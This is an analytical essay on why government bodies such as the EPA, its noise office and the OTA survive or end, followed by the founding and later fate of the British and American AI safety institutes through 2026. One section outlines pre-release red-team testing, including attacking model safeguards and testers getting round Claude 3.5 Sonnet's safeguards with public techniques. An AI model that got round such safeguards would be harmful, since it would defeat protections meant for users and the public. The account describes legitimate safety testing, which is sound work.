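Public concern about the environment has not obviously fallen since the early 1980s. Sierra Club membership nearly doubled between 1980 and 1983, which the club's staff attributed largely to the Reagan administration, and in a 2026 Gallup survey 66 percent of Americans said that the quality of the environment was getting worse. But the parties are now more divided. The Senate confirmed Ruckelshaus without a single vote against him, and it confirmed Zeldin by 56 to 42. When opinion on an issue follows party lines, a President loses few of his own supporters by ignoring the other side, so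 public concern puts less pressure on him. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will be able to hold hearings from January. In 1982, hearings backed by subpoenas did more than any lawsuit to end the Gorsuch period.

### What a later government could restore

Enforcement could recover within months if the agency still has staff who know how to do it, as Wood's data show for 1983. Funding can recover nearly as quickly because Congress sets the budget each year. After 1996, the agency regained its old funding in two years.

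Staff numbers take longer to recover. After 1983 they took four years to pass their 1980 level, and the agency was then rebuilding from a smaller loss. New employees also lack the experience of those who left, and long-serving staff who have retired are unlikely to come back. Darnall argues in the Observer that the agency has also lost research continuity and working relationships, which take years to rebuild.

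Replacing rules takes even longer. An agency has to propose a rule, take comments and answer them, which usually takes more than a year, and then defend the rule in court. A new administration in 2029 could replace most of the repealed standards by about 2031, but whether it could replace those for greenhouse gases depends on the Supreme Court.

If the EPA stops measuring something for three years, the missing measurements can never be made. An archive is easier to save because outside groups can copy its public pages before it closes, and the agency could keep the whole collection online for about $2 million a year.

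## Why some government bodies last and others do not

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) found that 251 of 426 US government agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the end of 1997, although people in Washington often say that agencies live forever. David Lewis, a political scientist, drew his list from the *United States Government Manual*, the official handbook of federal organizations. The list ranges from cabinet departments to large offices and excludes advisory commissions, research institutes and anything too small for the manual.

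About three in five of the agencies had ended. Lewis gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article. Scholars had long assumed that most agencies last, partly because few had counted how many ended. Herbert Kaufman did, and in a 1976 study he found only 27 endings among 421 agencies. But he compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973, so he missed every agency that opened and closed between those dates.

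### What Lewis counted as an ending

Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government had abolished it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions had all changed. Simply renaming an agency or moving it intact into a larger department did not count.

Many of the endings he counted were therefore reorganizations. In 1995 Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated railways and trucking, but gave its remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board, which later approved the Utah railway. By the same definition, Nixon's plan for the EPA probably ended several agencies in 1970, including the National Air Pollution Control Administration, whose staff continued much the same work.

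The count can also include agencies that have stopped working. The Bureau of Well Water, with its acting director and four staff, would count as surviving. Lewis's figures measure legal existence and give little information about capacity or output.

### Legal form and changes of party

To find out what made some agencies more likely to end, Lewis used a Cox model, a standard method for studying how long things last. For one characteristic it has the form

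*h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)*

Here *h(t)* is the risk that an agency ends at age *t*, given that it has lasted until then, and *h₀(t)* is that risk for an agency without the characteristic. The variable *x* is 1 if the agency has the characteristic and 0 if not. Lewis estimated *β* at about −0.7 for agencies created by statute. Since exp(−0.7) is about 0.5, these agencies faced about half the yearly risk of ending that agencies created by executive action did.

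An agency's risk of termination was also about 67 percent higher when the President came from a different party than the one in office at its creation, and about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. The risk more than tripled when an agency was created under one party's full control and the other party later gained full control. War more than doubled the risk, because Presidents reorganize the government to fight. An agency's size, which Lewis measured by whether it had its own line in the budget, made no clear difference.

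Government bodies created by statute may last longer partly because they have more support from the start. Congress usually passes a law to create a body that many members want, while a President can create one that hardly anybody else cares about. Lewis controlled for party and several other factors, but he had no measure of how popular each agency was when it began.

The EPA began by reorganization plan, and Lewis's first article does not separate such plans from other executive action. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, did so with a corrected version of the data, which excluded temporary agencies and contained 227 endings among 398. Compared with an agency created by executive order, the yearly risk in their Cox model was:

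- about 65 percent lower for an agency created by statute
- about 57 percent lower for one created by reorganization plan
- about 32 percent lower for one created by the order of a department head.

The difference in survival between agencies created by statute and those created by reorganization plan is well within the margin of error. Starting under a reorganization plan was therefore less risky for the EPA than it looked, although few agencies began this way.

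Another kind of protection is insulation, which means designing an agency to limit the President's control over it, for instance by giving its members fixed terms. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, points out that if insulated agencies are the ones that last, Presidents would gradually lose control of the executive branch. But insulation can't explain the EPA's survival, because the President can dismiss its administrator at any time.

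Politics also affects which agencies survive in Britain's parliamentary system, where the government normally controls the legislature. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to end agencies created by earlier ministers, especially those that attracted a lot of media coverage. Agencies that met their performance targets were no safer than the others, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

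### How the risk changes with age

Carpenter and Lewis found that a bureau's risk of dying starts low, rises for several years and then falls. The risk peaks at about five years in the raw data, and somewhere between five and twelve years in models that allow for politics and the economy. This only partly supports Anthony Downs's 1967 claim that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die.

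They explain this by how politicians learn. An agency's sponsors do not know at first whether it will do its job, and they find out mostly from rare and costly events such as scandals and accidents. In a simplified version of their model, the sponsors keep a running score:

*S(t) = Z(t) − λt*

*Z(t)* is the total damage the agency has done by year *t*, and *λ* is the damage an average agency does in a year. The sponsors close the agency when *S(t)* first exceeds a threshold equal to the cost of closing the agency plus an allowance for the value of waiting to learn more.

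Suppose *λ* is 1 and the threshold is 5. A scandal that does 8 units of damage in an agency's second year gives the agency a score of 8 − 2 = 6, so it closes. The same scandal after ten quiet years gives a score of 8 − 10 = −2, and the agency survives. Few agencies close in their first year because they have had little time to fail. The worst agencies close over the next several years, and most of the survivors are sound.

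The evidence that an agency's risk of termination falls later is stronger than the evidence that it rises early. When Carpenter and Lewis estimated each year separately, the risk was as high in the second year as in the fifth, and the difference between the first and fifth years was only just significant at the 10 percent level. They also concede that the same curve would appear if the coalitions that created agencies broke up after a few years, before the agencies had found new supporters.

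NEPA and the Clean Air Act are laws, so studies of programs fit them better than studies of agencies. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that Congress often restructures or ends federal programs, and argues that this is most likely when the balance of parties in Congress has changed greatly since the program began. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, told the Niskanen Center that a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing substantially or ending in each of its first ten years. At 4.5 percent a year, about 37 percent of programs would change substantially or end within a decade.

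### Surviving three years and fifty-six years

A constant yearly risk makes the arithmetic simple. If a body has a 2 percent chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting three years is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94 percent. Its chance of lasting fifty-six years, the time from 1970 to 2026, is 0.98 multiplied by itself fifty-six times, or 32 percent. Other levels of risk give these results:

| Yearly risk of ending | Survive 3 years | Survive 10 years | Survive 56 years |
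|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 57% |
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 32% |
| 4% | 88% | 66% | 10% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 0.3% |

The 4 percent row is close to the average in Lewis's data, where 251 agencies ended over about 6,500 agency-years. An agency's actual risk of ending changes with its age, so the table is only a rough guide.

Lasting three years is weak evidence that a body is durable, since nearly three-quarters of bodies would do so even with a 10 percent risk of ending each year. Lasting fifty-six years is much better evidence, but about a third of bodies with a 2 percent annual risk would last that long by chance. Looking only at survivors hides the role of chance. Patashnik thinks people believe government programs are immortal because they notice Social Security and the interstate highways and forget the programs that ended.

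### Five explanations for survival

Lewis's figures show which kinds of agencies are more likely to last, but not how a body survives a hostile government. The history of the three 1970 institutions suggests five explanations.

When a law imposes binding duties, outsiders can sue to restart work that officials have stopped. The Clean Air Act allows this through citizen suits, and the Calvert Cliffs decision allowed it under NEPA. But somebody has to bring the case, and a judge cannot make Congress fund the work. The EPA lost about a quarter of its staff in 2025, although all its statutory duties remained in force.

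The number of votes needed to repeal a statute also protects it. Repeal needs the agreement of both houses and the President, and most bills need sixty votes to get through the Senate. If Congress does nothing, the law stays. This fits Lewis's finding on statutes and the lower risk he found when different parties held the White House and Congress.

Congress has to vote for an office's funding every year, and if it does nothing, the money eventually runs out. In practice, negotiators start from the previous year's budget, so most programs do not have to be justified from scratch. But the many steps that protect a law from repeal do not protect its budget, because opponents can strip a program of its money without a vote on repeal.

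A third explanation is that people adapt to a law and then have reasons to keep it. Political scientists call this policy feedback, meaning that a policy changes the politics that later decide its fate. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik argued that a reform lasts if it breaks up earlier arrangements and leads companies and other groups to make investments that depend on it. In 1978, Congress let airlines choose their own routes and fares. The airlines reorganized their networks around large hub airports, and the old system became very hard to restore. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which cut tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, had no comparable group of defenders, and Congress soon began adding new breaks.

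Pollution law led to many such investments. A power company that has paid for equipment to remove sulfur from its smoke does not want a competitor to save money by polluting. State agencies built their staffs around federal grants and plans, and carmakers wanted one national standard. Such interests do not always prevail. The EPA repealed federal greenhouse gas limits in 2026, even though carmakers had worked under them since the 2012 model year. It is also easy to conclude afterwards that a law survived because enough people had adapted to it.

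Professional staff help a government body recover from an attack, as the EPA's long-serving employees did after Gorsuch left. But most of the evidence for this comes from the EPA. Experienced staff can also leave faster than an agency can replace them, and a hostile administrator can encourage them to go.

Lasting public support makes it politically risky to attack a government body openly. Such support helped defeat the riders of 1995, when Republican moderates feared their voters' reaction. But most people support clean air and water in general and have no opinion about any particular office, so opponents can close a small program without much public reaction.

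### The EPA's noise office

The same Congress passed the Noise Control Act and the Clean Water Act in the same month of 1972. The Noise Control Act required the EPA to identify the main sources of noise, limit the noise of new products and label noisy ones. The agency's Office of Noise Abatement and Control did this work and also had programs in the ten EPA regions. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on how agencies work, the office set noise emission standards, coordinated federal research and worked with industry and with state and local officials. The office received well under 1 percent of the EPA's budget.

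In early 1981 the White House budget office told the director of the federal noise control office that it was ending his funding and that the decision was not negotiable. Congress went along, and the money ran out in 1982, but Congress did not repeal the Noise Control Act. *The Dormant Noise Control Act and Options to Abate Noise Pollution* (Shapiro, 1992), a report for the Administrative Conference, describes these events and finds that, of the twenty-eight environmental, health and safety statutes Congress passed between 1958 and 1980, only the Noise Control Act lost its budget in this way.

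The official reason was that noise is a local problem. According to an EPA paper, only 61 cities had any noise program or legal authority over noise in 1972, but by June 1981 more than 300 cities of over 25,000 people had active programs. The agency expected that growth to continue. But the budget office had already made the decision, so the paper reads more like a defense of it than the reason for it. Some of the city programs had also grown with help from the EPA's noise office, which the Quiet Communities Act of 1978 had expanded.

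The noise program had many of the same legal protections as the air program, including a statute, mandatory duties and a citizen-suit clause, but nobody had a strong enough interest in using them. Environmental groups in 1981 were probably too busy defending the Clean Air Act.

Industry had adapted to the noise statute without coming to depend on the office that administered it. Once the EPA had set a noise limit for a product, states could not impose a different one, which was what manufacturers and transport companies wanted. The railroads even sued to make the EPA issue broader noise rules, because federal rules would displace local ones, and they won in 1977. After 1982 the existing limits still kept state rules out, and companies no longer had to worry about stricter federal ones.

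In 2023 a nonprofit group and one of its supporters finally used the citizen-suit clause. In its complaint, Quiet Communities (2023) said noise had gone "unstudied and unregulated by EPA" for four decades. The agency fought the case and pointed to Congress's decision to drop noise regulation, according to E&E News' *EPA fights push to regulate noise pollution*. In July 2026 a federal district court in Washington ruled that the EPA had unreasonably delayed some of its mandatory duties. The decision sets no new limits on noise, according to Kurtz (2026) in *EPA Noise Control Act Ruling*.

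The ruling shows that a binding duty can outlive the office responsible for it by more than forty years, but that it has little effect without staff to carry it out. *Not a Quiet Victory*, by the plaintiffs' law firm, Summit Law Group, observes that noise has changed a great deal since 1972. The EPA would have to get money from Congress, hire people and redo much of the research before it could write sensible rules.

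### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its members on the scientific and technical effects of laws and government programs. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, supervised it. By the early 1990s it had a budget of about $22 million a year and roughly 140 permanent staff, while the EPA had more than 17,000 employees. The OTA published several hundred studies in its lifetime.

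The new Republican Congress ended the OTA's funding in 1995. Its leaders said they were cutting Congress's own spending. Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans also resented the OTA for moving into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care, an expansion the Democratic majority had tolerated.

Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) saved a trivial amount in a federal budget of about $1.5 trillion, so cost alone is unlikely to explain why Congress chose to close it. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large. They suggest that closing an agency costs money at first and saves little later, since another body usually takes over its duties. The OTA was unusual because Congress could drop its work altogether, as no statute required anyone to obtain a report on new technology before acting.

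The same Congress attacked the EPA and the OTA in the same year. Clinton vetoed the bill that contained the EPA cuts, but he had no reason to fight for the OTA, which advised Congress and not him. No company had invested on the assumption that the OTA would exist, no state agency depended on its grants, and nobody could sue over a study it had not written. Its main supporters were the members of Congress who read its reports, and many of the most senior had just lost their committee chairmanships. The OTA's statute, like the noise office's, remained law.

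*Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares the Office of Technology Assessment with three other bodies that Congress tried to close in the 1980s and 1990s. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had regulated airline routes and fares, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, but the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The study concludes that an active network of people and organizations around an agency helps it resist closure. The endowment had supporters in many congressional districts because it gives grants to arts groups across the country. The two regulators had lost most of their purpose when Congress deregulated their industries, and companies had since learned to work without them.

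These two regulators are also evidence that regulating companies is not enough to keep an agency alive. The ICC had statutory powers, an expert staff and more than a century of history when it was abolished.

### How well the explanations fit the cases

| | Clean air program | NEPA | Noise office | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that outsiders can enforce | Yes | Yes, after the court ruling of 1971 | Yes, but unenforced for four decades | No |
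| Statute never repealed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Groups that depend on the work continuing | Many | Many, but some wanted faster permits by 2026 | Few | Few |
| Professional staff | Inherited in 1970 | Mostly in other agencies | New in the 1970s | New in the 1970s |
| Public support | Strong | Strong for the environment, little for the act itself | Little sign of it | Little known outside Washington |

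The entries are judgments, and somebody who knew the noise program well might change a few of them.

The clearest difference between the bodies that lasted and those that did not is whether outside groups depended on them. Environmental lawyers, state agencies and many companies needed the air program to continue, and opponents of federal projects needed NEPA. Few organized groups needed the noise office or the OTA as much. The pattern also holds for the bodies Congress tried to close, including the arts endowment, which regulated nobody but had grant recipients who depended on it.

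The next explanation is enforceable duties. Both surviving laws had them and the OTA did not, but the noise office had them too and did not last. Such duties seem to matter when organized groups are ready to sue, and those groups are more likely to exist where a law already gives them something to defend. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the duties from the effect of the groups.

Public support is a weaker explanation because few voters have heard of NEPA, which has lasted as long as the EPA. Support did matter when an attack became public, as in 1995. Inherited staff explain the EPA's recovery after 1983 better than they explain its survival. Inheriting staff also does little to explain why NEPA has lasted, since NEPA has never had much staff of its own.

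Difficulty of repeal ranks last of the five explanations because all four statutes stayed in force, so it cannot explain the differences between them. That ranking is a result of the cases chosen here. Across several hundred agencies, Lewis found that creation by statute cut the risk of termination by about half, which is stronger evidence than there is for any of the other four explanations. A statute helps a body remain in law, but whether the body keeps its money and staff depends more on who would complain if it lost them.

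Four cases are too few to establish any of this. Their outcomes were known before anyone compared them, which makes it easy to find features that fit. The cases are also not independent, since the noise office and the air program belonged to the same agency and faced the same hostile White House in 1981.

Luck could account for much of the pattern. If NEPA, the EPA, the Clean Air Act amendments, the noise office and the OTA, all created between 1970 and 1972, had each faced the same 2 percent yearly risk of ending, the chance of three or more lasting fifty-six years would have been about 19 percent. A better test would start with every body Congress created in those years, record who depended on each one after five years, and only then look up which survived.

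## How AI safety institutes were created in 2023 and 2024

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than a year later, the British and American governments had each announced an institute to test advanced AI models, without asking their legislatures for a law. Officials took up the subject well before the public made it a priority. In late 2023 most Americans were worried about AI, but hardly any named it when a pollster asked about the country's biggest problem.

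### Concern and salience in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Elon Musk supported the letter, according to IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce*. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the companies building the most advanced models, signed it.

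Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had testified to a Senate subcommittee two weeks earlier and asked Congress to regulate advanced AI, according to Morning Consult's *Americans Don't Know What to Think of AI Companies* (2023). News coverage had already alerted many members. A former congressional staffer wrote in Tech Policy Press that she had seen technology journalism catch lawmakers' attention before, but that early 2023 was different. Members proposed 181 federal bills on AI that year, more than double the 88 proposed in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, but very few became law.

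Public concern rose quickly too. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) reported that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38 percent in December 2022. Concern over local air pollution grew at about the same pace between 1965 and 1966, though the survey questions differ.

No pollster seems to have repeated for AI the question Gallup asked about pollution in 1965 and 1970, when people chose three problems from a list of ten. The nearest equivalents are these:

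| Kind of question | Pollution | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Are you concerned? | 69% thought local air pollution serious (1970) | 69% were concerned about its development (October 2023) |
| How does it rank on a list? | 2nd of 10; 53% put it in their top three (April 1970) | 11th of 15; 27% called regulating it a top priority (October 2023) |
| What is the most important problem? (no list) | 1% (May 1969), 25% (May 1971) | Under 0.5% (September 2023 to February 2024), 1% (March 2024) |

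The first two AI figures come from Axios' *Poll* (2023), which Morning Consult conducted in the last days before the Bletchley Park summit. Even the 27 percent overstates concern about AI compared with the 1970 figures, because people could call any number of the fifteen issues a "top priority". The figures in the last row are from Gallup (2024), whose category is "advancement of computers/technology". Gallup had no category for AI alone, and it may have counted some worries about AI under jobs. But in October and November 2023, the months of the American order and the British summit, nobody in its samples gave an answer in the technology category.

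Public opinion on AI in 2023 therefore resembled opinion on pollution in early 1969, when many people were already worried but few thought of the issue unprompted. When asked, people favored caution. In one YouGov poll, 58 percent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 23 percent opposed it. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, found similar majorities elsewhere, but it also shows that opinion was unsettled. The median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 1 percent in one survey and 15 percent in another that worded the question differently.

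Public attention to AI has grown, mostly since the institutes opened. The share of adults under thirty who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). In a later poll covered in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other over the previous year.

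### The British taskforce

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government gave it £100 million on 24 April 2023. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* presented it mainly as an economic project that would build national capability, pay for pilots in public services and help Britain compete. It followed the example of the taskforce that had bought COVID-19 vaccines. Safety mattered partly because businesses would not adopt systems they distrusted.

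Safety then became the taskforce's main focus. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned about the race to build powerful AI, became chair in June, and the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter published that autumn, claims that the taskforce's purpose had always been to evaluate and reduce AI risks, but the April announcement does not support this. When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, the institute took on only its safety research and testing. The work on public services and national capability stayed in the science and technology department as policy work.

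Sunak announced the institute on 26 October and launched it on 2 November, at the end of the summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including China, had signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI. A smaller group, without China, met on the second day to discuss testing. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies accepted that new models should be tested before and after release, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). They left each government to decide how and took on no legal duties.

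*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for the institute, states that its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, do safety research and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It also housed the staff for an international scientific report on AI risks, led by the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The government said the institute was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model.

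The British government called its AI Safety Institute permanent but did not create it by statute. A minister can set up a unit inside her own department without a vote in Parliament, and the institute's founding document went to Parliament only for information. In that document, the government promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until 2030, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. A later minister could withdraw that promise without legislation.

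Like the EPA, the UK AI Safety Institute inherited existing government staff, though on a tiny scale. The taskforce's research team became its core, and it received priority access to a £300 million network of public supercomputers. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers, aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, and had begun testing models before their release.

### The American institute

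President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Two days later, while Vice President Kamala Harris was in Britain for the summit, his administration announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) describes the institute's job as supporting the department's duties under the order. The institute was to help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to test new systems.

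NIST was a natural place for the new institute because it had worked with industry on standards for more than a century and was not a regulator. NIST has its own statute, but the institute had none. It was based on the executive order and a decision by the Commerce Secretary, so a new President could revoke the order and a new Secretary could change the decision.

One compulsory measure in the order used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law on industrial supplies for national defense, to make companies report the training of the largest models and the results of their safety tests. But the companies reported to the Commerce Department, and the order did not let the institute demand a model for its own tests.

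Biden's administration named the first leaders of the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became director, and Elham Tabassi of NIST became chief technology officer. The institute started with $10 million and about a dozen staff. It also got outside help from a consortium, which had about 280 member organizations by the first anniversary of Biden's AI executive order, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce.

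### From Seoul to San Francisco

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the British, American and Japanese institutes as one model, a technical government body that focuses on the safety of advanced AI and has no power to regulate. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 under the government council that coordinates science policy.

Other countries adapted the model to their existing institutions. In May 2024 Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, a research center it had funded since 2022. Canada set aside C$50 million in April and opened its institute in November. South Korea opened one the same month, inside a state electronics research institute. France planned an evaluation center but put more emphasis on innovation, and renamed the next summit in the series the AI Action Summit. A Chinese AI Safety Network also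 appeared, though Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement.

The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024. The EU's AI Act, which came into force that August, gave the Commission powers over general-purpose models that no institute had. From August 2026, the Commission can require documents from a company, test its model, order changes and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Araujo and colleagues still include the office in their comparison because it has a safety unit, evaluates models and represents the EU among the institutes.

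At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the EU and the ten countries that had backed testing at Bletchley declared that they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety through their institutes. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) describes nine more governments as pledging institutes at the summit. This overstates the summit's effect, since Japan and the EU already had theirs. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with such a body, not including Germany, Italy or Australia.

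The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its members were nine countries and the EU, with Kenya as the newcomer. They presented their first joint test, of Llama 3.1, which Meta had already released for anyone to download.

### How a test before release works

Practice varies between institutes and between models, but a test usually goes as follows:

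1. The company agrees to give the institute access to a model that it has not yet released. Testers may get the version customers will use, or one with some safeguards switched off, which gives a better idea of what a determined criminal could do with it.
2. The testers choose which risks to examine. The British institute began with four: misuse by criminals or terrorists, harm to society such as bias and manipulation, weak safeguards, and abilities that could lead people to lose control of a system. Governments have an advantage on weapons because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.
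3. The testers set the model tasks, such as answering a biologist's laboratory questions or breaking into a practice computer network, and compare its scores with those of earlier models and sometimes of human experts.
4. They attack the safeguards, trying to get answers to requests that the developer meant the model to refuse.
5. They give the company their findings and may share them with other governments. The company decides whether to fix the problems, delay the release or go ahead. The institute may publish a summary later.

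The amount of access matters because a model can fail a task many times before it succeeds. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of breaking into the practice network on each attempt. A single attempt will probably fail, and the testers might conclude that the model can't do it. Ten independent attempts give about an 89 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Testers with a few days of access will miss some of what users find in a few months. The British government accepted in the institute's founding document that a test might not reveal the limits of a system's abilities, and that the institute would never certify a model as safe.

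In one of the first published tests, the British and American institutes jointly examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards, which the American testers got round with techniques that were already public. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results four weeks later, so the public could not use the findings before the release, though the company may have.

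### When a company declines

The British and American institutes could not test a model before release if the company refused. They had no power to order a company to hand over a model, delay its release or fine it for refusing. They could test a released product as any customer would, or test a model that its developer had published for download, as the network did with Llama. They could also complain to ministers or the press, but a government would have needed new legal powers to compel the company.

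Sunak's government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that developers would not be "marking their own homework". Each developer could still decide whether anyone else got to examine its models in time. Several companies had told Sunak earlier in 2023 that they would give the taskforce priority access, but the founding document committed the government only to seeking the same access for the institute.

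Companies had reasons to cooperate, since they could learn from government specialists in weapons and hacking, and cooperation made them look responsible while Congress was discussing regulation. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed the British institute. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release.

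This dependence also worried critics, who feared, according to Araujo and colleagues, that close relations with industry could make the institutes less impartial. An institute that embarrasses a company may find its next model harder to obtain, because the company can be less helpful without formally refusing.

### Legal form and powers

| Body | Start | Host | Legal instrument | First budget and staff | Powers over companies |
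|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | November 2023 | Science and technology department | Ministerial announcement | £100 million for the taskforce; 23 technical researchers by February 2024 | None; tests by agreement |
| US | November 2023 | NIST | Commerce Department decision under an executive order | $10 million; about a dozen staff | None; tests by agreement |
| Japan | February 2024 | Science policy council | Government decision | Unclear | None; issues guidance |
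| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision, then the AI Act | €46.5 million; more than 140 staff planned | Information, tests, orders and fines from August 2026 |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre | Government designation | $37 million for the center in 2022 | None; mainly research |
| Canada | November 2024 | Federal industry department | Government announcement | C$50 million | None; research and tests |
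| South Korea | November 2024 | State electronics research institute | Government decision | Unclear | None; research and tests |

The budgets for the UK, US, EU, Singaporean and Canadian bodies come from Araujo and colleagues. The figures cover different periods, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

Only the EU's office had a statute that assigned it duties and made companies answerable to it. South Korea came closest to this. Its parliament passed a general AI law in December 2024, a month after its institute opened, but the law permits the science minister to run such an institute without requiring it. The other institutes rested on decisions that the same government or the next one could reverse without a vote.

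Founding the institutes without legislation had advantages in 2023. A bill might have taken years, and few members of Congress or Parliament could have written sensible limits for models that nobody outside the companies had tested. The British government argued that it had to understand the technology before it could regulate it. But once its sponsors leave office, an institute founded this way needs the support of people who did not create it. In 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, was still preparing a bill to write the American institute into law, according to MeriTalk. He told a hearing that it was "unhealthy" for every administration to "spin up a brand-new agency".

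## What had become of the AI safety institutes by late 2026

The American and British institutes both reached their third anniversary in November 2026, each under a new name. The American institute had lost three directors, and the presidential order behind its creation had been revoked. Since June, the administration had also kept it from publishing its reports on AI models. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff and was still publishing, but it depended on access to American models, and for some weeks that autumn it was unclear whether it would keep that access.

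### The American institute after January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The US AI Safety Institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up by its own decision, and the new Secretary, Howard Lutnick, did not reverse it. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left within weeks.

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center stayed inside NIST, the federal standards laboratory, and would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks" in hacking, biology and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to look for hidden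 weaknesses in foreign models and to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

The more damaging changes came in 2026. In April the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models, and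 by August members of Congress were asking why.

The center also had little influence on the government's main AI decisions that summer. On 2 June Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance (Mondaq, *AI*, 2026). *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the order gave the job of developing classified tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), although the center had been testing models for two years.

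Later that month the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from the public. It lifted the controls at the end of June. The center seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer found that the center's evaluations had little effect on the outcome. The decision resulted from a power struggle among people close to the President, including his chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary.

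CAISI got its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), from an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. On 12 October CNA, a Singapore news outlet, relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

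### What the center still does

Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in the summer that it was still testing advanced models and doing research. It had also kept some respected specialists, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher.

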